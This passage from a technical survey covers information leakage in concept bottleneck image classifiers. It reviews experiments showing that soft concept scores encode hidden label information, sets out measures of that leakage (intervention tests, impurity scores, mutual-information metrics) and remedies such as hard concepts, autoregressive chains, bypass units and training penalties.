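Margeloiu and colleagues looked for signs of this with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on an output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. Independent models had the same problem as joint ones, so training the concept predictor on the label cannot be the whole cause. But Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the error figures.

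The bird data may also be a cause. Since every photograph of a species has the same concept values, the encoder cannot learn from the training data that a wing pattern is found on the wing. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this idea with pictures of three playing cards, in which each concept was the presence of one particular card. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the right card. They then used only eleven cards in six fixed hands. The Two, Three and Four of Hearts always appeared together, so the encoder could not learn which was which. The saliency for most concepts no longer identified the right card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%. In these models, the score for the Four of Clubs could also accurately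 predict the presence of the Six and Nine of Diamonds.

A more direct test is to change part of the image and measure the change in a concept's score. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the part of a photograph that a concept refers to and, for comparison, a part that belongs to another concept. On birds, covering the relevant part changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. In one picture, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was hidden. In photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was wider (0.144 against 0.095). For a label-free model, which takes its concepts from a language model, the two changes were almost equal on birds (0.053 and 0.052).

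Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make such shortcuts accurate. Suppose that s other facts about an image, such as "red breast: yes", each imply the concept in question with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each fact holds in at least a fraction β of images. Then some predictor that uses only those other concepts has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that are each 95% reliable and present in 30% of images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. So an encoder could predict wing colour with over 90% accuracy without using any pixels of the wing.

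More varied training data helped in experiments by Raman and colleagues, who compared images that agreed on one concept but differed in others and recorded the largest change in that concept's score. Once the training data contained half of the available concept combinations, this change fell to 0.06 on artificial images and 0.14 on the photographs. But variety did not fully solve the problem. On artificial images of squares and triangles whose shapes were independent of each other, seven-layer encoders had perfect accuracy, yet changes to pixels outside the relevant shape could still move a concept score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those changes were deliberate attacks, however, and may not resemble anything in a real picture.

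Raman and colleagues point out that predicting a concept from the wrong part of the image is a different fault from leakage. An encoder that uses only the wing can still use the four-value code, and one that predicts the wing from the head may pass on a plain yes or no with no hidden information. Correlation can lead to both faults, because a score that responds to the whole bird is likely to vary with other features that distinguish its species.

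Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, give an example in which the two may have occurred together. They covered the relevant parts of a picture of a green violetear, a hummingbird, and the scores of several affected concepts went up instead of down. Two of the four concepts they display became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. They regard this as consistent with hidden species information in the scores. But this is one picture, and the model may have had enough correct concepts left to identify the species.

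### Concepts that mean nothing

If soft scores work like coordinates, concepts should be useful to a label predictor even if they have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each "concept" by a random flat boundary through the space of possible images, and every image on one side counted as "yes". The task was again to tell odd from even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with soft scores |
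|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. Even a random boundary divides the images, and knowing which side an image falls on gives some information about its digit, so the accuracy in the yes-or-no column is not leakage in the strict sense. The additional accuracy from soft scores grows from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred.

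The same thing happens when the concepts are words instead of boundaries. Many recent models use CLIP to score concepts that a language model has proposed. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues replaced the bird descriptions written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones identified bird species as well as GPT-3's did. The accuracy of random phrases fell only slightly with 256 phrases, but sharply with 64. Phrases that combined colours with "wings", such as "red wings", did worse than random phrases in large numbers, since they all measure similar things, but better in small numbers. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that even when CLIP was used without a trained label predictor, random words did about as well as descriptions from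 a language model.

CLIP describes an image with a list of 512 numbers, and this is why 512 random phrases are enough. Each phrase produces one mixture of those numbers. Someone who knows two different mixtures of two unknowns, say 2a + b and a − 3b, can solve for a and b, and the same works for 512 mixtures of 512 unknowns. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned this into a theorem. Let the image network describe an image with d numbers, and let a concept layer with k units compute random mixtures of them, without any training. For any weighted sum of the original numbers, with weights w, the best approximation from the concept layer has an expected squared error of at most

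v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d, where v is the largest variance of the description in any direction. When k reaches d, the error is zero. In that case the random layer loses nothing that a simple classifier could have used.

This leakage can occur even if the label never influenced the encoder and every concept is accurate. The extra information comes from the precision of the scores multiplied by their number. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore treats a label predictor's use of irrelevant concepts as a separate source of leakage, alongside extra information within each concept. In an example from Wang and Paschke, a user might see a model recognise cats by "body paint" and "doors", which are concepts meant for vehicles.

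Meaningless concepts usually do worse when the label predictor may use only a few of them. Srivastava and colleagues limited models to an average of five concepts per class. With CLIP's image network, a random layer identified bird species with 25% accuracy, compared with 31% for a label-free model and 60% for their own method, which uses an object detector to check that concepts are visible in the training images. But with a different image network, the random layer reached 69%, compared with 54% for the label-free model. So good accuracy with only a few concepts doesn't prove that the concepts match their names.

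Some designs make the problem worse through simple algebra. In label-free models, the concept layer is often a weighted sum of the network's description h, and the label predictor is a weighted sum of the concepts. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one:

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

If there are enough concepts, training can therefore arrive at whatever W would have worked best without them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built two such models for 100 classes of everyday images, one using terms from Roman law as concepts and the other using random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Both were more than 85% accurate, and switching from relevant concepts to meaningless ones made almost no difference. They then put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, so that the two stages no longer merged into one. Accuracy with meaningless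 concepts fell by about 25 points but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing, so these concepts still carried a good deal of information about the images.

Even a sensible concept's score may not measure what the concept's name suggests if the score comes from CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given concept. In 40% to 50% of cases, the images without the concept scored higher. CLIP seems to score a concept partly by how often it goes with the class in the image, so a high score for "long tail" may mean little more than that the picture looks like an animal that normally has one.

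## How is leakage measured?

The simplest check on a concept bottleneck is to compare its concept predictions with human annotations, but a model with high concept accuracy can still leak, as the four-value code for "black wings" shows. Parisini and colleagues make the same point with pairs of trained models. The two models in each pair have matching accuracy but respond differently when someone replaces their predicted concepts with the true values.

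### What happens when a person corrects the concepts

Interventions can expose leakage because they overwrite any extra information a concept score carries. Suppose a label predictor has learned to predict "migrates" when the score for "black wings" is 0.10 or 0.97. A person then confirms the wing colour of every bird, entering 0.97 for black wings and 0.03 for other wings. Every score still rounds to the same value as before. But the model now predicts "migrates" for all black-winged birds and no others, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

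Parisini and colleagues use a single intervention score, S_int, to summarise how a model responds to corrections, and they compare other measures of leakage against it. But a model can respond poorly for reasons other than leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark that makes the cause easier to trace. It contains pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents, and a known rule links a robot's body parts to its type. For example, pointed feet make a robot more likely to be a Glorp.

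In one experiment, the concepts covered only the six foot shapes in the training data, but 40% of the test robots had other shapes, so correcting the concepts could not indicate whether those robots' feet were pointed. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly but only 77% of the others.

To separate leakage from such problems, Skirzyński and colleagues also intervened with the model's own answers. They rounded each concept prediction to yes or no and entered the result as if a person had supplied it. The model's yes-or-no answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information that was in the original score but not in the rounded answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots on which they intervened. The last three rows are for a label-free CBM.

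| Concepts | Own answers entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Those people would list from the training robots | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With automated concepts, the model did about as badly with its own answers as with the true ones. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that it relied on leakage. The test may overstate the problem somewhat, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. For example, a score of 0.55 for a barely visible knee properly indicates that the label predictor should not rely on it.

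On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept reduced a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% but raised that of a model with human-annotated concepts from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run. Skirzyński and colleagues did not report the test with the model's own answers for this comparison, so some of the drop could reflect a mismatch between a concept's human meaning and its meaning in CLIP.

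### Predicting one concept from another's score

Another approach is to search the scores for information about the wrong concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and other researchers proposed two such measures in 2023. For the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), one trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept j from the score for concept i, and records its AUC as P̂ᵢⱼ. True concepts often predict each other too, so one repeats the exercise with true values in place of the scores to get Pᵢⱼ. With k concepts, the score is

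OIS = (2/k) √( Σ (P̂ᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)² )

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each concept paired with itself.

If the concepts "black wings" and "long beak" are independent but the wing score also encodes the beak, the AUC for predicting the beak from the wing score is 1 instead of 0.5. The other three entries are unchanged, so the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. Because the formula squares the differences, missing information raises the score just as extra information does, so an encoder that is merely inaccurate also gets a positive score.

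The *niche impurity score* (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several scores. For each concept, it excludes the concept's "niche", the scores whose association with the concept exceeds a threshold, and tests how well the remaining scores together predict the concept. The NIS is the resulting AUC, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. Parisini and colleagues find faults in this measure. One problem follows from the definition, because at a high enough threshold a concept's own score may fall outside its niche, and the remaining scores then predict the concept very well without any leakage.

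Neither measure uses the label. If migration is not a concept and is unrelated to the other concepts, the four-value code has an OIS of 0, even though half of the information in the score is hidden. Researchers still use both measures to evaluate remedies. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reports OIS and NIS for models with a complete concept set and for models with some concepts removed.

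### Counting leaked bits

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures based on mutual information. *Concept-task leakage* (CTL) expresses the task leakage from a concept with score ĉᵢ and true value cᵢ as a share of the entropy of the label y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the four-value code, the score carries 1 bit of information about migration and the true wing colour carries none. Half the birds migrate, so H(y) is 1 bit. The CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

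The subtraction removes the information that the concept legitimately carries about the label, so the highest possible CTL depends on the task. With 200 equally common bird species, H(y) is 7.6 bits. An attribute found in half of the species carries 1 bit about the species, or 13% of the total, so the CTL of its score can be at most 0.87. A model's overall CTL is an average over its concepts, which can make concentrated leakage look small. If one of 112 scores encoded the exact species and the other 111 leaked nothing, the average would be below 0.01.

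*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) compares two scores with each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / Nᵢⱼ)

Here i and j are different concepts, and Nᵢⱼ is a scaling factor based on their entropies. The comparison needs two concepts because the true value of "black wings" already removes all uncertainty about black wings, so no score can carry more information about them.

If the wing score also encodes the beak, the two scores share 1 bit while the true concepts share none, so the numerator is 1 bit. Moreau and colleagues use a slightly different scaling, dividing by the square root of H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ). The wing score has an entropy of 2 bits and the beak score 1 bit, which gives an ICL of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

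The two measures overlap. Suppose the wing score and the beak score both encode migration. Each then has a high CTL. Because the scores share this information, the ICL is also high, even though neither score contains anything about the other's concept. This may help explain why Moreau and colleagues found a strong correlation between CTL and ICL in a model that sorts news articles by topic using their text and pictures. They also found that the concepts the model detected worst had significantly higher CTL than the others. Low concept accuracy can therefore be a useful warning sign, although high accuracy doesn't rule out leakage.

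### Estimating information from a sample

As *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes, concept representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers have to estimate these quantities or use substitutes for them. One could sort the scores into bins and count them, but the result would depend on the bin width.

Parisini and colleagues instead use a nearest-neighbour method known as KSG, with three neighbours. To compare two scores, one plots each of N images as a point, with one score on each axis. One then finds the distance from each point to its third-nearest neighbour and counts how many other images lie within that distance on the first score alone (n₁) and on the second score alone (n₂). The estimate is

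I ≈ ψ(3) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)]

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the scores are independent, many images will be close on one score and far away on the other. With 1,200 evenly spread points, about 60 images will be that close on each score, and the estimate is roughly ln 3 + ln 1,200 − 2 ln 60 = 0. If the scores were so closely linked that only 20 images were, it would be about 2.2 in natural units, or 3.2 bits.

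The method needs enough images to fill the space around each point. This is easy with single numbers but much harder with the vectors of a concept embedding model, where even the nearest neighbours tend to be far away.

Parisini and colleagues tested their measures against the intervention score in eight dataset settings. The correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. At the lower end, two models with similar CTL could still respond quite differently to corrections. Because the intervention score is only an indirect sign of leakage, the correlations show that CTL helps predict how a model will behave, but not that it accurately measures how many bits leak.

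They also measured models with hard concepts and got values near zero. A good measure should find this, because a rounded score can leak information only through its mistakes. If it is wrong 3.4% of the time, like the average attribute in Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, those mistakes can carry at most 0.21 bits. For 112 such attributes, though, the limit adds up to 24 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. Nothing suggests that trained hard models come close to this limit, but a low average per concept doesn't rule it out.

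### Information that appears only in combination

CTL examines one score at a time, and ICL examines pairs of scores without the label, so both can miss information that predicts the label only when scores are combined. Suppose the score for "black wings" also encodes whether a bird migrates, and the score for "long beak" also encodes whether it eats fish. All four properties are independent, and each holds for half of the birds. The label is the *exclusive-or* of migrating and eating fish, meaning it is "yes" when a bird does exactly one of the two.

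| Migrates? (hidden in the wing score) | Eats fish? (hidden in the beak score) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Half of the migrating birds have the label "yes", and so do half of the others. The wing score alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, and neither does the beak score, so CTL is 0 for both. The scores are independent of each other, so ICL is 0 too. Yet the two scores together determine the label, even though the true concepts contain no information about it. A label predictor that only compares a weighted sum of the scores with a threshold could not recover the label for every bird, but a small neural network could.

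Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this gap by treating all the scores together. They define leakage as the information that the scores carry about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the exclusive-or example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the measure finds the whole hidden bit. It also catches a substitution that CTL would miss. Imagine four equally common bird species, one for each combination of wing colour and migration, and a "black wings" score that encodes only migration. The score and the true concept each carry 1 bit about the species, so CTL is 0. But the score adds a full bit to what the true concept reveals, and the conditional measure is 1 bit. (Concept accuracy would also expose this model, since its wing predictions would be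 no better than chance.)

The conditional measure has the opposite weakness when the concept set is complete. If the true concepts already determine the label, H(y | c) is 0 and the scores can add nothing. For example, suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two named concepts, and the encoder computes it in advance and adjusts both scores to reflect it. CTL can then be as high as 1, while Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0.

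Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the concept scores. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses. They tested this method on artificial data with a known source of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the concept scores and influenced the label. Raising b should therefore reduce the leakage.

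The estimates fell as b rose in nearly all configurations. The clearest trends came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. This can happen because the second classifier has more inputs and may overfit, and so do worse on new data than the first. The experiments show that the measure usually moves in the right direction, but they do not compare it with a known number of leaked bits.

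### Information the model does not use

Mutual information measures the information in a score, whether or not the label predictor uses it. If the four-value code used 0.900000 and 0.900001 instead of 0.90 and 0.97, the score would still contain the second bit in principle, but that bit would hardly affect an ordinary label predictor's output.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a case like this among their robots. A concept embedding model had no concept for the unfamiliar feet, but a simple classifier trained on robots with such feet could tell from the model's vectors whether the feet were pointed, with 99% accuracy. When the researchers trained the classifier on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones was between 30% and 90%, depending on the training run. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

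Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage with Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a score for how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision, as when a model recognises a cat partly by "doors". They report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer. But relevance is a property of the concept's name. If "black wings" is relevant to a species, information hidden in that concept's score could still influence the decision, even though the concept looks appropriate.

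A low leakage score can also mean that the model bypasses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four designs on the robot task, training each design once. ProbCBM represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors, and ECBM, an energy-based design, trains concept detection and label prediction together.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
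| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM looks almost free of leakage, but it predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image until someone intervenes, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information about the label. It predicts the label from the concepts only after an intervention. With concept labels supplied by CLIP, ECBM classified 83.8% of the robots correctly before any intervention and 66.2% after the researchers had corrected at most one concept per robot.

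## What stops leakage, and is all leakage harmful?

Leakage distorts a concept bottleneck's answers only if the encoder puts extra information into the concept scores and the label predictor has learned to use it. Remedies work on one or both of these steps, and most of them reduce accuracy, lengthen training or do both.

### Independent training and hard concepts

Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept values. These are always 0 or 1, so the predictor never receives a "black wings" score of 0.10 during training and cannot learn that 0.10 stands for "migrates". The encoder's score may still contain that information, and the predictor may respond slightly differently to 0.03 and 0.10, but training has not tuned that difference to the label.

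This protection lowers accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained soft models in all three ways on the bird photographs. The independent model was 72.8% accurate at identifying species, and the best joint model was 82.7% accurate. But when the researchers corrected concepts, the joint and sequential models quickly lost accuracy, while the independent model became more accurate.

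Hard concepts go further, because rounding the scores removes the bit about migration altogether. Havasi and colleagues use a variant that keeps some of the encoder's uncertainty. For each input they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts at random according to the encoder's probabilities, run the label predictor on each set, and average the answers. This approximates

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c)

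where the sum runs over all possible sets of concept values c. The probabilities now affect the answer only as weights in an average. Suppose again that half of the black-winged birds migrate, and half of the others. An independently trained label predictor then gives "migrates" a probability of 0.5 whatever the wing colour. With a score of 0.10 the average is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.5, and with 0.03 it is also 0.5, so the code has no effect.

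### Can yes-or-no concepts leak?

Parisini and colleagues argue that a hard, independently trained model cannot leak, by definition. Yet Mahinpei and colleagues found that 100 random yes-or-no concepts were enough to classify digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy, and they warn that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

The two papers measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Parisini and colleagues compare predicted concepts with annotated ones and count only the information that the predictions add. In the digit experiment, the yes-or-no values were the true values of the random concepts rather than an encoder's predictions, so the leakage by this measure was exactly zero. Mahinpei and colleagues were asking how much information any set of yes-or-no values can carry. A set of k such values can carry up to k bits, and telling odd from even takes only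 one.

The same arithmetic applies to sensible concepts. The 112 bird attributes can encode far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. An accurate set of hard attributes can therefore identify a species through a combination that no reader would notice. Every attribute keeps its stated meaning, so this isn't leakage, but the list can still be a poor explanation.

To prevent leakage, the model also has to be hard and independently trained. Rounded scores can still leak information through the encoder's mistakes. A label predictor trained on the encoder's output could learn to use those mistakes, but one trained on the true concepts can't, because it doesn't see them during training.

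### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard models partly to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, but not both, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50%. If the model samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of its samples will have both and another quarter will have neither.

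Their remedy is to predict the concepts in a chain, where each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once the model has sampled "fur: yes", the probability of scales falls to 0, and after "fur: no" it rises to 1. Corrections need an extra step because a person may correct a concept late in the chain, after the model has sampled the earlier ones. The model then weights each sample by the probability of the corrected value given that sample's earlier concepts. If the person enters "scales: yes", every sample with fur gets a weight of 0, so the model also revises its answer about fur.

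Besides the bird data, Havasi and colleagues used hospital records from 17,289 patients to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 through 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In the table's concept columns, a case is counted as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | All bird concepts right | Bird species right | All patient concepts right | Warning score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
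| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, in a chain | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all 112 bird attributes right, yet its species accuracy was 82%. The chain model was nearly as accurate on species and predicted the attributes far better.

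Some of the improvement on birds may come from the hard models' longer training and more flexible label predictor. They trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports a later comparison in which both kinds trained for 100 passes. The species accuracies were lower, but the chain model still came first, with 76.1%, compared with 70.8% for a soft joint model and 64.4% for a hard independent one.

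By Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, the chain took about five times as long to train as a soft model on the bird data and seven times as long on the patient data. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) capture links between concepts with a faster method. They freeze a finished CBM and train a small added module that estimates how the concept logits vary together, so when a person corrects one concept, the related logits move too. On the bird data, the module took 12 minutes to train, compared with two hours for the CBM itself. It raised species accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4% and made corrections more effective, but they tested it on only this dataset.

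### A deliberate bypass

No hard model can recover information that its concepts lack. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a bypass of unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for the patients and 100 for the birds, which the label predictor receives along with the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues had found that an extra unlabelled unit did not stop the named ones from leaking, but their units were soft and jointly trained. In Havasi and colleagues' model, the named concepts are hard and the label predictor trains on their true values, so the training objective does not favour hiding the missing information in them.

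A user can also switch the bypass off. A small extra network then predicts the unnamed units from the named concepts, so the answer depends on the named concepts alone. When Havasi and colleagues withheld some concepts from training, models with the bypass on were as accurate as leaky joint models, and switching it off made them perform like hard models built without one. Corrections still worked with the bypass on, though less well on birds when training had included only one or two groups of related concepts.

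The bypass also provides a way to estimate how much the concept set lacks. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. Take again the four equally common species defined by wing colour and migration, and suppose that a photograph reveals both. If "black wings" is the only concept, it supplies 1 of the 2 bits, so C is 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a rougher check. If soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept set may be irrelevant to the task, or experts may need to refine it.

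The unnamed units may not match anything a person would recognise, and 100 of them can encode far more information than is needed to identify the species. A bypass protects the named concepts by keeping the hidden information in a known place, but a reader still cannot tell what that information is.

### Averaging over random dropout

Rounding also discards information about uncertainty that can be useful. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the uncertainty without the leakage. They used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. They left it on after training, ran the encoder many times on the same input, rounded each result to yes or no, and took the average. If 70% of the runs give "yes", the concept's score is 0.7.

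They tested this on artificial data and on a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' digit task in which the concepts never occur. Each test had two possible labels, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Test | Soft | Soft, averaged over dropout | Hard | Rounded, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 83.7% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Concept unclear for one of the labels | 99.7% | 99.3% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
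| Odd or even, without the concept digits | 67.3% | 64.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

Averaging soft scores barely reduces the leakage, because each score still depends on how far the input lies from the concept's boundary. Rounding the scores before averaging them removes most of this dependence. For an input far from the boundary, nearly every run gives the same answer, so the average stays close to 0 or 1.

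In the middle test, the concept was clear for every example with one label and impossible to determine for every example with the other. The model could therefore infer the label from its own uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it meets the usual definition of task leakage, since the true concept carries almost no information about the label and the score carries a lot. The method may not help much in practice. When the digit task included all the digits, rounding and averaging gave 59.8% and plain rounding gave 59.6%.

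### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow some leakage but confine it to places where a reader can find it. Their label predictor is a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups through a series of tests. They first train the tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, then try to split each final group further using the soft scores of the concepts that led to it. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must come from extra information in the scores.

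In one example, the hard tree cannot distinguish red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. The extended tree separates them by checking whether the encoder's probability for "solid breast pattern" is below 70%. A reader can see that the model uses the encoder's confidence, and for which birds, but not why the encoder is less confident about one species.

The leakage at each split is the amount by which the split reduces entropy. Suppose a group contains 50 birds of each of two species, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the split produces two groups of 50, each with 40 birds of one species and 10 of the other, 0.72 bits remain, so the split has leaked 0.28 bits.

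Overall accuracy improved only slightly. With 45 bird concepts, the hard tree classified species with 46.5% accuracy, the extended tree with 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft scores throughout with 55.6%. Some groups gained more. In a test with the digits 6, 8 and 9, one group's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, with 0.23 bits of leakage. With scores from a jointly trained encoder, the group's accuracy reached 80.7%, but leakage rose to 0.97 bits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the full trees become hard to read for large datasets.

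### Penalising extra information

Another approach is to change the training loss so that the encoder has a reason to leave extra information out. Almudévar and colleagues give each yes-or-no concept a fixed target score m, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Their loss is in effect

L_Y + β L_C + (γ/2) Σ (z − m)²

where z is the encoder's score for a concept, the sum runs over the concepts, and β and γ set the weights. The last term pulls the scores of all black-winged birds towards 3, whether or not they migrate. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which drowns out codes made of small differences. In terms of information, the penalty reduces I(z; x | c), what a score reveals about the input beyond its own concept.

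To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant properties out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed when the true concepts were already known. The task on MPI3D, a set of images, was to name an object's shape.

| Model | MPI3D: uncertainty removed | MPI3D: shapes right | Birds: uncertainty removed | Birds: species right |
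|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard, in a chain | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The measurement shows no reduction in leakage for the chain model, but it uses the model's scores before they become yes-or-no values. The model's low accuracy on MPI3D suggests that the extra information stayed in the encoder and did not reach the label predictor. The strong penalty removed this information from the scores and led to almost the same accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy is not a defect, because the concepts alone were not enough for the task.

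The penalty works less well on varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, even the strong penalty lowered the figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. A low figure can also be misleading, because the measure covers only the properties that the researchers left out and can miss information about the label itself. On a second set of artificial images, the figure was only 2.5% with the weak penalty, yet the model still named every shape correctly, while the chain model named 30% correctly.

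*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead penalises I(x; c), all the information that the concept layer keeps about the input, while rewarding information about the label. This penalty is less selective because it also covers the information that the concepts are supposed to carry. The paper reports equal or better label accuracy in most comparisons across six kinds of model. For a soft joint model, label accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and the oracle impurity score, which measures stray information about other concepts, fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

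Stronger compression alone cannot explain the benefits, because the paper's measurements show that the concepts of ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than those of the penalised models. The paper suggests that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. Missing concepts also affected impurity more than the penalty did. Removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the species raised the penalised model's impurity score from 2.0 to 13.2, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary model with all its concepts.

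### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* starts from the problem of missing concepts and argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. A concept set is complete if the input contains almost no further information about the label once the concepts are known, so that I(y; x | c) is close to 0. Real concept sets are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. For example, if recognising reptiles depends on scales but the concept set omits them, a model that does not leak will miss reptiles however well it is trained.

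Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes *benign* leakage, which requires that each concept's representation split into two parts. The first, c̄ᵢ, is what an intervention overwrites. The other, rᵢ, is a residual that the intervention leaves alone. With r for all the residuals together, the two conditions are:

Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localization: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

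Here ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts and c₋ᵢ for their true values. Sufficiency means the residuals contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localization means the part a person can correct adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

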